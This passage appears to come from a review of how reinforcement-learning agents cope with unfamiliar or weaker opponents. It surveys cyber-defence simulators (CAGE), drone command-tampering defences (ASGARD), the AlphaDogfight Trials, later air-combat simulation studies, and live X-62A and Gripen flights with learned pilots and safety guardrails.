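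Some failures come from the simulator's rules. *SoK* (2026), a review of learning methods in cybersecurity, switched the order in which attacker and defender move. A defender trained to move second then did slightly worse (−21.0), while one trained to move first did much worse (−72.7). *CybORG++* (2024) found errors in the CAGE 2 simulator. Some defensive actions did not work as intended, and some break-ins did not show up in the defender's observations. A defender trained there may have adapted to these errors, which a real network would not have.

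### Stronger attackers and noisy scores

The fourth challenge has several defending agents and generates a new network for each game. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) tested the challenge's two standard learned defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against an attacker that concentrates on causing damage. The attacker's preferences were set by hand, and it was not trained against either defender. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, both about six times the usual loss.

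Any defender would suffer part of that loss, because this attacker does more harm with each machine it controls. The percentages that Rice and colleagues report imply that a hand-written defender that always knows which machines the attacker holds would score about −275, so most of the damage is avoidable in principle. But the learned defenders lack that knowledge, and the result does not separate the loss due to narrow training from the loss due to missing information. KEEP's losses also grew gradually, rising from 187 points to 317, 325, 539, 773 and 928 as the researchers changed the standard attacker in stages.

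These changes are much larger than the noise in the scores, but many differences between published defenders are not. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 games, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch three times with a corrected version of its training program, the results ranged from −190 to −317. The penalty for restoring machines accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The researchers know of no defender in real use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

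Attackers that learn can do still more damage. *Trident* (2026) used a trained language model to plan attacks in the simulator, and these attacks worsened the defenders' scores in CAGE 4 by 628% on average. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) also trained attackers, then used them to retrain the defenders. The defenders improved against the new attackers and remained robust against the original scripts, so they avoided the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues saw in their runner.

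### Drones with altered commands

Narrow training did less harm in a study of simulated drones. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) trained controllers to fly a four-rotor drone to a series of target points. At each step, the controller's policy issues four commands: pitch moves the drone forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed. An attacker alters one or more commands after the policy issues them but before they reach the motors, so the drone can crash even when the policy chooses well.

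An earlier method, ARMOR, trains a control policy to withstand false sensor readings, but it sends the policy's commands to the motors without checking them. ASGARD adds a monitor, a small network between the policy and the motors that corrects each command.

Training has two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the drone's position and motion along with information that would not be available in flight, such as which command the attacker is altering and by how much. The teacher condenses all this into a summary of 15 numbers, $l$. From the summary, the policy chooses a command $a$, and another network predicts the drone's next state if nobody interferes, $\hat{s}$. The monitor $M$ receives the summary, the prediction and the possibly altered command $a'$. It learns to recover the command that the policy intended by minimising

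$$\lVert M(l, a', \hat{s}) - a \rVert^2.$$

The attacker interferes in only some of the training steps, so the monitor also learns to leave correct commands alone.

In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same summary from the drone's last 80 steps of motion and commands, without any information about the attack. A student monitor learns to copy the teacher's corrections. The student networks and the policy then fly the drone.

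### Training on one command and testing on the others

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested unfamiliar attacks by training both methods with tampering on only one command, then tampering with each of the other three in turn. The table gives the share of missions in which the drone came within five metres of its target in time and without crashing. The "main" columns come from the main experiment, which did not restrict training to one command.

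| Altered command | ARMOR, main | ARMOR, pitch only | ARMOR, gain only | ASGARD, main | ASGARD, pitch only | ASGARD, gain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25% | – | 16% | 95% | – | 44% |
| Roll | 23% | 18% | 14% | 94% | 80% | 81% |
| Thrust | 68% | 50% | 64% | 97% | 60% | 96% |
| Gain | 85% | 80% | – | 94% | 91% | – |

After training on pitch alone, ARMOR finished 49% of missions on average and crashed in 35%. ASGARD finished 77% and had a reported crash rate of 7%, though the separate rates of 12%, 6% and 5% average nearer 8%. After training on gain alone, ARMOR finished 31% and crashed in 57%, while ASGARD finished 74% and crashed in 9%.

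ASGARD did much better than ARMOR on unfamiliar attacks, but training on one kind of attack lowered its success rate more. Its average success rate against roll, thrust and gain attacks was 95% in the main experiment and 77% after training on pitch alone, a drop of 18 points. ARMOR's fell by only 9 points, from 59% to 49%, because it was already low. If brittleness means the size of the drop, ASGARD was more brittle, even though it was the better controller in every test.

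ASGARD probably generalises because its monitor always has to recover the policy's original command, whichever command the attacker alters. The policy computes its command from the summary, so a monitor that learns to do the same can repair any of the four. By contrast, a CybORG specialist trained on B-line learns where one attacker goes, which is of little use against an attacker that goes elsewhere.

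A monitor trained on pitch alone could learn to repair pitch and copy the other three commands unchanged, which would work as well in training as a more general method but fail in the test. The results suggest that ASGARD learned something more general, though unevenly. After training on gain alone, it finished 96% of missions with altered thrust but only 44% with altered pitch. In most of the failed pitch missions, the drone stayed in the air but did not reach its target.

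Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained a plain controller, without the monitor or the summary. Telling it about the attacks during training made little difference. It finished about 40% of missions when the attacker altered a single command. When the attacker altered all four commands at once, the plain controller and ARMOR crashed every time, while ASGARD finished 67% of missions.

ARMOR did worse when the change to the roll command started small and grew. It crashed in every mission, after finishing 23% of missions in the main roll test, while ASGARD finished every mission. This attack is not weak, because the change keeps growing, but its slow start gives ASGARD's student network a history from which to estimate the interference.

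The comparison favours ASGARD in one respect, since ARMOR's designers built it to handle false sensor readings, not altered commands. The unfamiliar attacks also resembled the familiar ones, because both kinds added an error to a command. None of the attackers learned to exploit ASGARD's monitor, so the results do not measure ASGARD's worst-case performance. All the flights were simulated and used one model of drone.

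## The AlphaDogfight Trials: simulated F-16s against scripted, learned and human opponents

In August 2020, a learned program called Falco won all five of its simulated dogfights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot. Its developer, the small company Heron Systems, had just won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams that DARPA had started eleven months earlier. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the account of the organisers, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). APL built test opponents of graded difficulty, from an aircraft that flies in a straight line to one that learned by self-play. With this range of opponents, the Trials could have shown whether learned pilots cope with cruder opponents as well as with skilled ones, but the published results leave much of that question open.

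### The simulated fight

Both sides flew the same simulated F-16, built on JSBSim, an open-source model of flight physics. Each agent received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft.

The aircraft carried no missiles, and their guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was in a narrow cone ahead of it, within one degree of where its nose pointed. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

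$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000,$$

and zero at any other distance. The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet, so close shots count for much more than distant ones. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, the cone spared the teams from having to teach an agent when to pull a trigger. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told the magazine that training data for that decision are very sparse.

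An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived for five minutes, the fight was a draw.

### The organisers' test opponents

The simplest test opponent, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. APL built such agents, which ignored the other aircraft, mainly to check that commands reached the simulator properly.

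"Rosie", one grade up, made small changes in altitude and speed on a schedule. Other agents in this grade did react to their opponent, following a few fixed rules. For example, if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose, the agent flew straight at it at full speed.

"BUD FSM" represented a novice pilot. FSM stands for finite-state machine, a program that sorts the fight into one of several states and follows a script for each. An agent of this type that detected an opponent closing from behind could slow down sharply so that the opponent overshot. The most advanced opponent, "AlphaMav0", represented an expert pilot and learned through self-play without human input.

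Zombie and Rosie are simpler adversaries in how they behave. Both sides always flew an F-16, so the organisers did not test cruder equipment.

All eight teams fought APL's agents in November 2019, in January 2020 and on the first day of the final. DeMay and colleagues give no scores for individual test opponents. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, show a training curve against BUD FSM but no contest results against it. Neither group describes a finalist losing to Zombie or Rosie, but neither reports that the finalists always beat these agents, so the lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that the finalists handled them well.

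Even a perfect record against APL's agents would have shown little about unfamiliar opponents, because APL gave those agents to the teams before the first event and kept supplying updated ones to practise against. Entrants in the CAGE Challenges could likewise practise against the scripted attackers. Defeats in the first event would also be hard to interpret. Aviation Week reports that the teams' agents were struggling to fly the aircraft at that stage, so a loss to Rosie might have been due to poor flying rather than narrow training.

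### How much practice went to weak opponents

An agent that has learned to beat a simple opponent may forget how if it rarely faces that opponent in later training. The teams' opponent pools guarded against this to different degrees.

Once Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, was winning more than half its fights against easy scripted opponents, the engineers added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its component policies and agents that mimicked rival teams. After 100 fights against each opponent, the training program began to favour harder ones, within the limits of 0.2% and 11.7% described earlier. One training opponent, Randy, moved at random at every step, so PHANG-MAN did practise against an opponent with no skill.

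At the lower limit, a weak opponent appears about 20 times in 10,000 fights, compared with about 333 times if all opponents had equal shares. The minimum keeps some practice going, but forgetting could go unnoticed for a long time because the program rated each opponent by the last 100 fights against it. If PHANG-MAN suddenly became unable to beat an opponent it had always beaten, its last 100 results against that opponent after 10,000 more fights would be about 80 wins and 20 losses, and the program would still rate the opponent as easy. A training run lasted tens of thousands of fights, so extra practice might come late or not at all.

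Agents probably faced weak opponents even less often under APL's scheme. APL trained each new agent against frozen earlier versions, estimated every version's skill with Elo ratings, and usually chose the more skilled ones more often. DeMay and colleagues say that this supplies varied opponents of similar strength and so prevents overfitting. But the only weak opponents in such a pool are the agent's own early versions, whose bad flying may be quite unlike a Zombie's perfectly straight flight. DeMay and colleagues mention no minimum share for these early versions.

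Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against its league of 102 agents. Bell said the agents differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and he credited them with enabling Falco to beat any opponent it faced. Aviation Week does not report how often Falco met each agent, so the size of the league does not show how much practice Falco had against weak opponents.

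Aurora Flight Sciences, another finalist, also mixed simple and learned opponents. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, explain that Aurora's agent trained first against scripted agents and the company's own rule-based pilots, then through self-play with a population of agents. The curriculum also varied the starting position, from the agent directly behind its opponent in the easiest fights to the opponent directly behind the agent in the hardest. Starting positions matter because an agent that always wins quickly sees few defensive situations, and weak opponents rarely force it into one.

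### Lockheed's specialists

PHANG-MAN contained three separately trained policies, each able to fight a whole dogfight alone:

- The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent's tail, into a region from which the opponent could not dislodge it.
- The aggressive shooter attacked from any angle, including head-on, and earned most for close shots.
- The conservative shooter earned the same for a shot at any distance and tried equally hard to avoid being shot from near or far.

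No policy was best against every opponent, and results also depended on the starting position. For instance, the aggressive shooter did better when it started with an advantage, and the control zone policy did better when neither side had one.

A fourth network, the selector, chose between the three policies ten times a second. The complete agent won at least as often as the best of its component policies against every opponent, and considerably more often against many. Unlike the CybORG rule, which picked a specialist once per game, PHANG-MAN's selector responds to the current state of the fight, so it can switch policies mid-fight and never has to identify the opponent. It used a different mix of policies against Randy than against a copy of itself.

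The agent's results still depended on its opponent, even with the selector. Pope and colleagues tested thirteen versions of the complete agent in 100 fights against each of several opponents. The table gives wins minus losses for four versions against two of the component policies.

| Version | Against the conservative shooter | Against the aggressive shooter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 9b | 36 | 49 |
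| 10 | 12 | 36 |
| 11b | 43 | 36 |

Versions 10 and 11b did equally well against the aggressive shooter, but 11b did far better against the conservative one. That gap, 31, is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 13 over 100 fights, like the one between 9b and 11b against the aggressive shooter, easily could be. A team that tested only against the aggressive shooter would have had no reason to prefer 11b to 10.

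Lockheed entered version 9b because it had the highest total margin over these two opponents and an early version of PHANG-MAN. The engineers chose these three agents, all Lockheed's own, because they resembled rivals' earlier entries. The choice of 9b therefore depended, as training does, on predicting what the opponents would be like.

The rounding differences described earlier, of about a millionth, also reversed fight results on a different type of graphics processor. In response, the engineers cut the networks' inputs to six decimal places and their commands to two. The lower precision did not seem to affect skill much. The total margin over 300 fights was 111 before the change, 98 when the selector used the shortened numbers, and 116 when every network did. This sensitivity is separate from overfitting to an opponent, because the opponents had not changed. It means engineers need to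 test an agent on the hardware that will run it.

### Heron against Lockheed

In the knockout rounds, Heron beat Aurora 17 kills to 2, and Lockheed beat another small company, PhysicsAI, 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final.

Most fights in the final ended in the first exchange, as the two aircraft flew at each other and fired. Falco often survived with little health left. When PHANG-MAN survived that exchange, it could usually gain and keep a good position.

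Pope and colleagues suspect that their training caused PHANG-MAN's loss to Falco. Fights between accurate shooters end quickly and leave little shooting to learn from, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health during training. An aircraft with that much health can survive an exchange that would destroy it in the contest, so it can benefit from giving up a close shot for a better position in the next exchange. In the final, PHANG-MAN broke off its attack inside 800 feet while Falco kept coming. PHANG-MAN also had no data on its opponent's health, so it could not adjust its tactics when one more hit would win the fight.

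If that explanation is right, the failure came from the simulator rather than the opponent pool. PHANG-MAN had trained in a simulation where head-on exchanges were less dangerous than in the contest. Adding more head-on attackers to the pool would not have corrected this while the health setting stayed the same. But Pope and colleagues only suspect that this is the explanation, and they do not report retraining PHANG-MAN with normal health to check it.

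Bell had a different explanation. Falco issued about ten commands a second, while many rivals, including Lockheed, issued fifty. He said this made Falco's aim smoother, so it kept its opponent in the one-degree cone during the fractions of a second when the opponent's own aim was off. Lockheed's figures do not entirely fit this explanation, since PHANG-MAN landed 7% more shots than Falco. But its shots came from farther away, and a shot from 2,000 feet does half the damage of one from 1,000 feet. Both causes may have contributed.

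### The altitude floor and the human pilot

In earlier trials, Bell said, the Heron agents that preceded Falco flew through the floor almost half the time when they were on the defensive. Even an unskilled opponent might have exposed this weakness. Heron concentrated on eliminating these crashes before the final.

The human pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won the first four fights quickly with head-on shots. In the fifth, Banger changed tactics, using aggressive turns to survive the early passes and prolong the fight, which he took down towards 1,000 feet. Bell saw this as an attempt to make Falco hit the floor, but Falco stayed above it and won.

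Heron's retraining apparently worked, though only one fight tested it. Lockheed had more evidence about its own agent, version 9b, which never hit the floor in its 300 test fights, while its opponents hit it eight times.

The 5–0 score is limited evidence of performance, even in this simulator. If each fight is independent, an agent that wins only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning five in a row. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

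Several features of the contest favoured the machines. They received the opponent's exact position at all times, which no real sensor can guarantee and which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Banger watched through a virtual-reality headset, with extra displays that were supposed to give him the same information. GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that came sixth in the contest, points out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. Banger did benefit from not having to endure the physical strain of hard turns.

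The tactics that won the fights broke the rules under which pilots train. To prevent collisions, those rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of one another and limit how directly they may attack head-on, but the simulator enforced neither rule. Banger said that such rules build habits, and that he might not be comfortable steering towards a possible collision or taking a head-on shot, a reluctance the AI would exploit. In this respect, the human pilot was the one facing an unfamiliar opponent. Falco's tactic might still be useful in a real battle, where the rules would not apply, but the result partly measures how quickly a person can abandon a safety habit.

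Banger also had the advantage of being able to learn from one fight to the next, while the organisers froze the agents during the event. But the five fights lasted only about ten minutes in total. The adversaries that beat OpenAI's simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers had 20 million time steps to find a weakness, and the published accounts of the Trials describe no comparable search against Falco. Banger's failure to find a weakness in five fights is therefore poor evidence that Falco had none.

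DARPA ran the Trials to prepare for live flights and, eventually, for aircraft that fight alongside people. It did not present the result as a reason to replace pilots.

### Seven agents for pilot training

Another Air Force project from the same period compared learned pilots over a wider range of situations and found no overall winner. In the Not So Grand Challenge, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid eight companies to develop and test artificial opponents for trainee pilots. *Despite AI imperfections, the 'best of' AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, by Aptima, the company that led the work, summarises the outcome. Aptima tested seven AI pilots in more than 70 scenarios, which varied the starting positions, weapons and fuel. It scored each pilot on 11 measures, including kills, losses, fuel use and time spent within range of the enemy's weapons.

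Every AI pilot did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and each had its own strong and weak tactics within a scenario. The Trials were unlikely to reveal this variation because their knockout rounds always began from neutral positions with the same aircraft and weapon. Aptima's summary gives no scores for individual pilots, so it does not show how badly they failed. The scenarios also varied the conditions of a fight more than the opponent's skill, so the results are evidence of uneven performance in general, not of weakness against simple opponents.

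Aptima proposed using the differences by having an automated "librarian" pick the best AI pilot for each scenario or trainee. It could also swap pilots during a fight. The librarian resembles Lockheed's selector, but it chooses among whole agents from different developers. It would need reliable scores for situations like the current one, so it could still choose poorly in an unfamiliar situation.

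The project also describes failures in the Air Force's existing computer-generated opponents, which follow fixed scripts. Experienced trainees learn to predict them, while novices can make mistakes so unusual that the script has no response. Unskilled opponents can therefore cause trouble for hand-written programs as well as learned agents, when the programmer writes rules only for the moves a competent pilot would make.

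### Simulation studies in 2025 and 2026

Later research has produced many more simulated fighter pilots but often tests them in narrow conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies and finds that they frequently use evenly matched fights between identical aircraft. It sorts the limitations that researchers report into four groups: unrealistic sensors, a narrow range of scenarios, idealised communication and slow simulation. Poor performance against unfamiliar opponents is not a separate group, perhaps because few studies measure it.

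Some studies test agents only against the opponents they trained on. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) uses three levels of opponent, similar to APL's, in order of difficulty: an unarmed aircraft that follows a simple script, an aircraft with weapons and countermeasures, and a learned pursuer. All three stay fixed through training and evaluation, so an agent's success rate against the unarmed aircraft measures whether it can still beat a simple opponent it knows, but not how it would handle a different one.

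Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*. They trained F-16 agents for two-against-two missile combat beyond visual range, using opponents that followed rules written by experts. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. But the researchers warn that the policy may overfit to these predictable opponents because they never adapt, and looking skilful against a familiar opponent does not rule this out. Their design limits how much of the aircraft's behaviour can overfit, because the learned policy controls only the engagement. Hand-written rules handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base.

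A training method can also exclude weak opponents. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting to fixed opponents and simple self-play, and propose a pool of opponents that grows during training. The pool starts with a hand-written expert. A learned policy may join only after its win rate against that expert passes a threshold, and the program ranks opponents by difficulty when it has to remove some. Their agents learned faster and won more often than those trained by standard methods. However, such a selective pool gives agents little practice against poor or erratic flying, so the higher win rate may not carry over to opponents who fly that way.

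Agents are harder to train in more realistic simulations. In *ACE*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco trained agents first in simplified games and then in JSBSim, the flight model used in the Trials. The agents learned reliably in the simplified games when the rewards were well designed. In JSBSim, agents that faced randomised goals, limited information or a live opponent more often oscillated or settled on poor tactics. Greco lists better sampling of opponents among the improvements needed. Because the flight physics and the opponent both became harder to handle, these results do not show how much of the trouble came from the opponent.

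In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) tested a change of aircraft rather than a change of opponent. They trained a policy only on the F-16, then had it fly four other types of aircraft without retraining, using a low-level controller adjusted to each one. It won 45.5% of fights on average. The policy kept some of its skill, but judging how much it lost would also require knowing its win rate in the F-16 and how capable the other aircraft are.

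The most direct report of failure against simpler behaviour comes from a study of small drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an intercepting drone and its target learned by playing against each other. Agents sometimes responded poorly or even crashed when an opponent hovered or flew erratically. A hovering target should be easier to catch than one that dodges, so it was probably difficult because it was unfamiliar. The agents had trained only against each other's latest version, and the researchers suggest using more varied opponents. They list these failures among the study's limitations but give no failure rate, so their frequency is unknown.

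*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* tried such a remedy. Agents trained against a population of opponents did better in most comparisons than agents trained against a single opponent. Training sampled all opponents equally 70% of the time. In a pool of thirty, this would give each opponent at least 2.3% of the fights, more than ten times Lockheed's minimum.

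## The X-62A: learned pilots in live dogfights and intercepts

In September 2023, learned policies flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human pilot. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the jet from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had also staged the AlphaDogfight Trials. They are good evidence that a learned pilot can fly safely outside a simulator, but much weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar opponent, because the test teams chose the opponents and the Air Force has kept the scores secret.

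### How a policy controls the aircraft

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat jet that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A learned policy connects to it through a Lockheed Martin module called SACS. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that SACS passes the aircraft's state to the controlling program and converts the program's commands into lower-level ones. According to Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, ACE's agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle. On any F-16, a flight computer converts stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces.

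The aircraft's safety limits do not depend on the policy. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes a system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the site that this made every test no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

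Singletary and colleagues built a gentler system, Guardrails, which takes control gradually. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. Let $h$ be the margin to the nearest limit, and $\varphi(t, x)$ the state that the aircraft would reach after $t$ seconds of the manoeuvre, starting from state $x$. The margin that matters is the smallest one along the way:

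$$m(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi(t, x)\big).$$

(The full version also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state from which the aircraft can stay safe.) Guardrails leaves the pilot's commands unchanged while this margin is large, and mixes in more of the escape manoeuvre as the margin shrinks.

In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and airspace limits throughout and exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. No learned policy flew in these tests, but the calculation that enforces the limits does not depend on who issues the commands or what the opponent does. It could therefore keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude even if unfamiliar tactics caused a learned policy to make errors. It would not stop the policy from losing the fight, and the tests did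 not include a limit on distance from another aircraft.

### From simulated opponents to crewed jets

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports twelve flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. ACE's agents dogfought other AI agents, while agents from AFRL's own programme fought one simulated adversary beyond visual range. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) adds that four developers supplied ACE's agents and that the tests varied the starting conditions, adversaries and simulated weapons.

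In September 2023, a crewed F-16 replaced the simulated opponent. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the X-62A fought it over two weeks from various starting positions, some of which put the X-62A at a disadvantage. The two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents but never had to take over. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

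The agent now faced a real opponent but did not have to find it, because the F-16 carried a pod that sent its position and motion to the X-62A over a data link. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, explained this setup in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* and noted that the data contained some noise, unlike a simulator's. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said that the team wanted to isolate variables and would add sensors later. An enemy pilot would not supply this information and might conceal it. Search, an Air Force test pilot, noted in 2025 that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries.

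Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during another dogfight in May 2024. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reports that the X-62A came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16 and had made about two dozen similar flights since September. The Air Force's official account, *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, mentions only a "simulated threat", which may mean that F-16.

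In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. Kohler's Air Force statement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the aircraft autonomously intercepted an airborne target but gives neither the type of target nor the number of intercepts. Those details come from Lockheed Martin, which supplied both the sensor and the agent. In an August 2026 release, the company reported 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Kohler told the magazine that people had locked onto the targets in earlier tests, whereas the agent now did this itself.

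Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, describes the agent manoeuvring into position against the T-38 but does not mention the T-38 fighting back. The flights therefore tested the agent's ability to work from a real sensor more than its ability to outfight an opponent. Lockheed's figure is a count of completed intercepts, so we can't calculate a success rate without the number attempted. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, an agent that fails one time in ten would have about a 6% chance of the same result.

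### What differed from simulation

After the first flights, Hefron said in DARPA's announcement that the team had no major issues but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not list. In 2024, Valpiani spoke of many such differences. The agents received nearly perfect data about the opponent, so poor sensing cannot explain all of the sim-to-real gap.

Shield AI, one of ACE's developers, reports in its case study *Autonomy for the World* that pilots in early flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added this as a constraint in training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

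The company had bought Heron Systems, whose agent Falco won its simulated fights with close, head-on attacks that the rules for real training flights would have restricted. A similar reward in training may explain the aggressive closing in flight. If so, the fault lay in the reward, and training against a wider pool of opponents would not have fixed it.

Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. They could also switch between versions of the same agent in the air, as Valpiani explained in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Kohler counts over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Changing the agents this often is a good way to repair faults quickly, but it means that the 21 flights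 do not measure any single policy. Each version probably flew against the human pilot only a few times, too few to reveal an occasional failure.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes live tests of a small interceptor aircraft. The first tests went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the policy or the system that perceived the target. To test the policy alone, they had it chase virtual targets, in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one. The policy could intercept a virtual target, so they concluded that it had transferred successfully from simulation.

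They also identified specific mismatches between training and flight. The policy had trained on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but earlier flights had supplied it only 10 to 20 times a second. Training engagements stopped when the interceptor reached its target, whereas in flight the aircraft passed through the virtual target and then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again. The official accounts of the X-62A flights contain nothing this specific, so outsiders cannot tell how large the mismatches were or how many remain.

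### Judging safety as well as winning

According to Defense News, the agents that beat human pilots in simulation had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from overstressing the aircraft. Valpiani says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that live dogfights began only after simulations showed the AI was routinely safe.

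Valpiani told Defense One that trust in this programme meant achieving a fight's objectives while following the norms of human pilots. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the official list of requirements, which covers the aircraft's flight limits, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, the zones where weapons may be used, and clear lines of fire.

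According to the official account, the agents met this standard. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by The War Zone, says the campaign had no violations of the training rules. Kohler reports that during the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI.

Shield AI says it expected its agent, before flying live, to achieve a kill rate above 90% when it started on the offensive and a death rate below 10% in defensive fights. It also scored how smoothly the agent controlled the aircraft and how accurately it fired. Reasons to call off a live fight included dropping below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

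The company does not name the opponents used to calculate these percentages, and the choice could determine whether an agent passes. If one opponent appears in 5% of the offensive fights, an agent can lose every fight against it and still reach 95% by winning all the others.

### How unfamiliar the opponents were

Hefron compared the problem to a self-driving car that does well on the closed track where it trained but fails in downtown San Francisco. ACE's live dogfights stayed fairly close to the training conditions, since the agents had trained on simulated F-16s and the crewed opponent also flew an F-16. Valpiani said the school understood such fights very well, including how people win, lose and make mistakes. This made it easier to spot unusual behaviour by the agent.

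The move to a crewed F-16 tested generalisation because a human pilot can still do things that a simulated opponent never did. The official accounts do not explain how freely the pilot could improvise, so it is unclear how severe the test was. Copp describes both jets twisting and looping for position, which suggests a contest once the fight began. But the team set the starting positions, and a pilot who had to keep a safe distance could not try every manoeuvre that might confuse the agent.

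Students at the Test Pilot School played a major role in designing the tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It helps that people other than the agents' developers did this, but their priority was to build up the tests safely, not to find the opponent that an agent handled worst. Finding the adversaries that beat KataGo and the simulated robots took long searches against a frozen policy, which would be slow, expensive and dangerous with two real jets. The published accounts also do not describe a live opponent that deliberately flew badly or followed a crude script, so we can't tell from them whether a simpler adversary would cause trouble.

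The scores might have helped, but officials withheld them for "national security reasons", according to Defense One. The public statements are hard to interpret. Copp reports that some versions were already beating human pilots, but doesn't say how often. In December 2023, according to DefenseScoop, Kendall said that "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test" and attributed this to faster reactions. Faster reactions should help against many opponents, but KataGo also had general advantages over people and still lost to a weak player with the right strategy.

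Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter pilot AI wins 99.9% of engagements, but he did not say who the opponents were. The figure probably comes mainly from simulation, because it implies one loss in a thousand engagements, and the few dozen live flights by then are unlikely to have included that many.

### Saab's flights with Centaur

The Swedish manufacturer Saab ran a second live programme with the German company Helsing, whose agent, Centaur, fights beyond visual range. Sweden's defence procurement agency funded the work, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Centaur flew three times in a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two flights were "via a simulator". This seems to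 mean a real Gripen flew against simulated opponents, since a project official told Janes that the aircraft took off with the agent aboard on 28 May.

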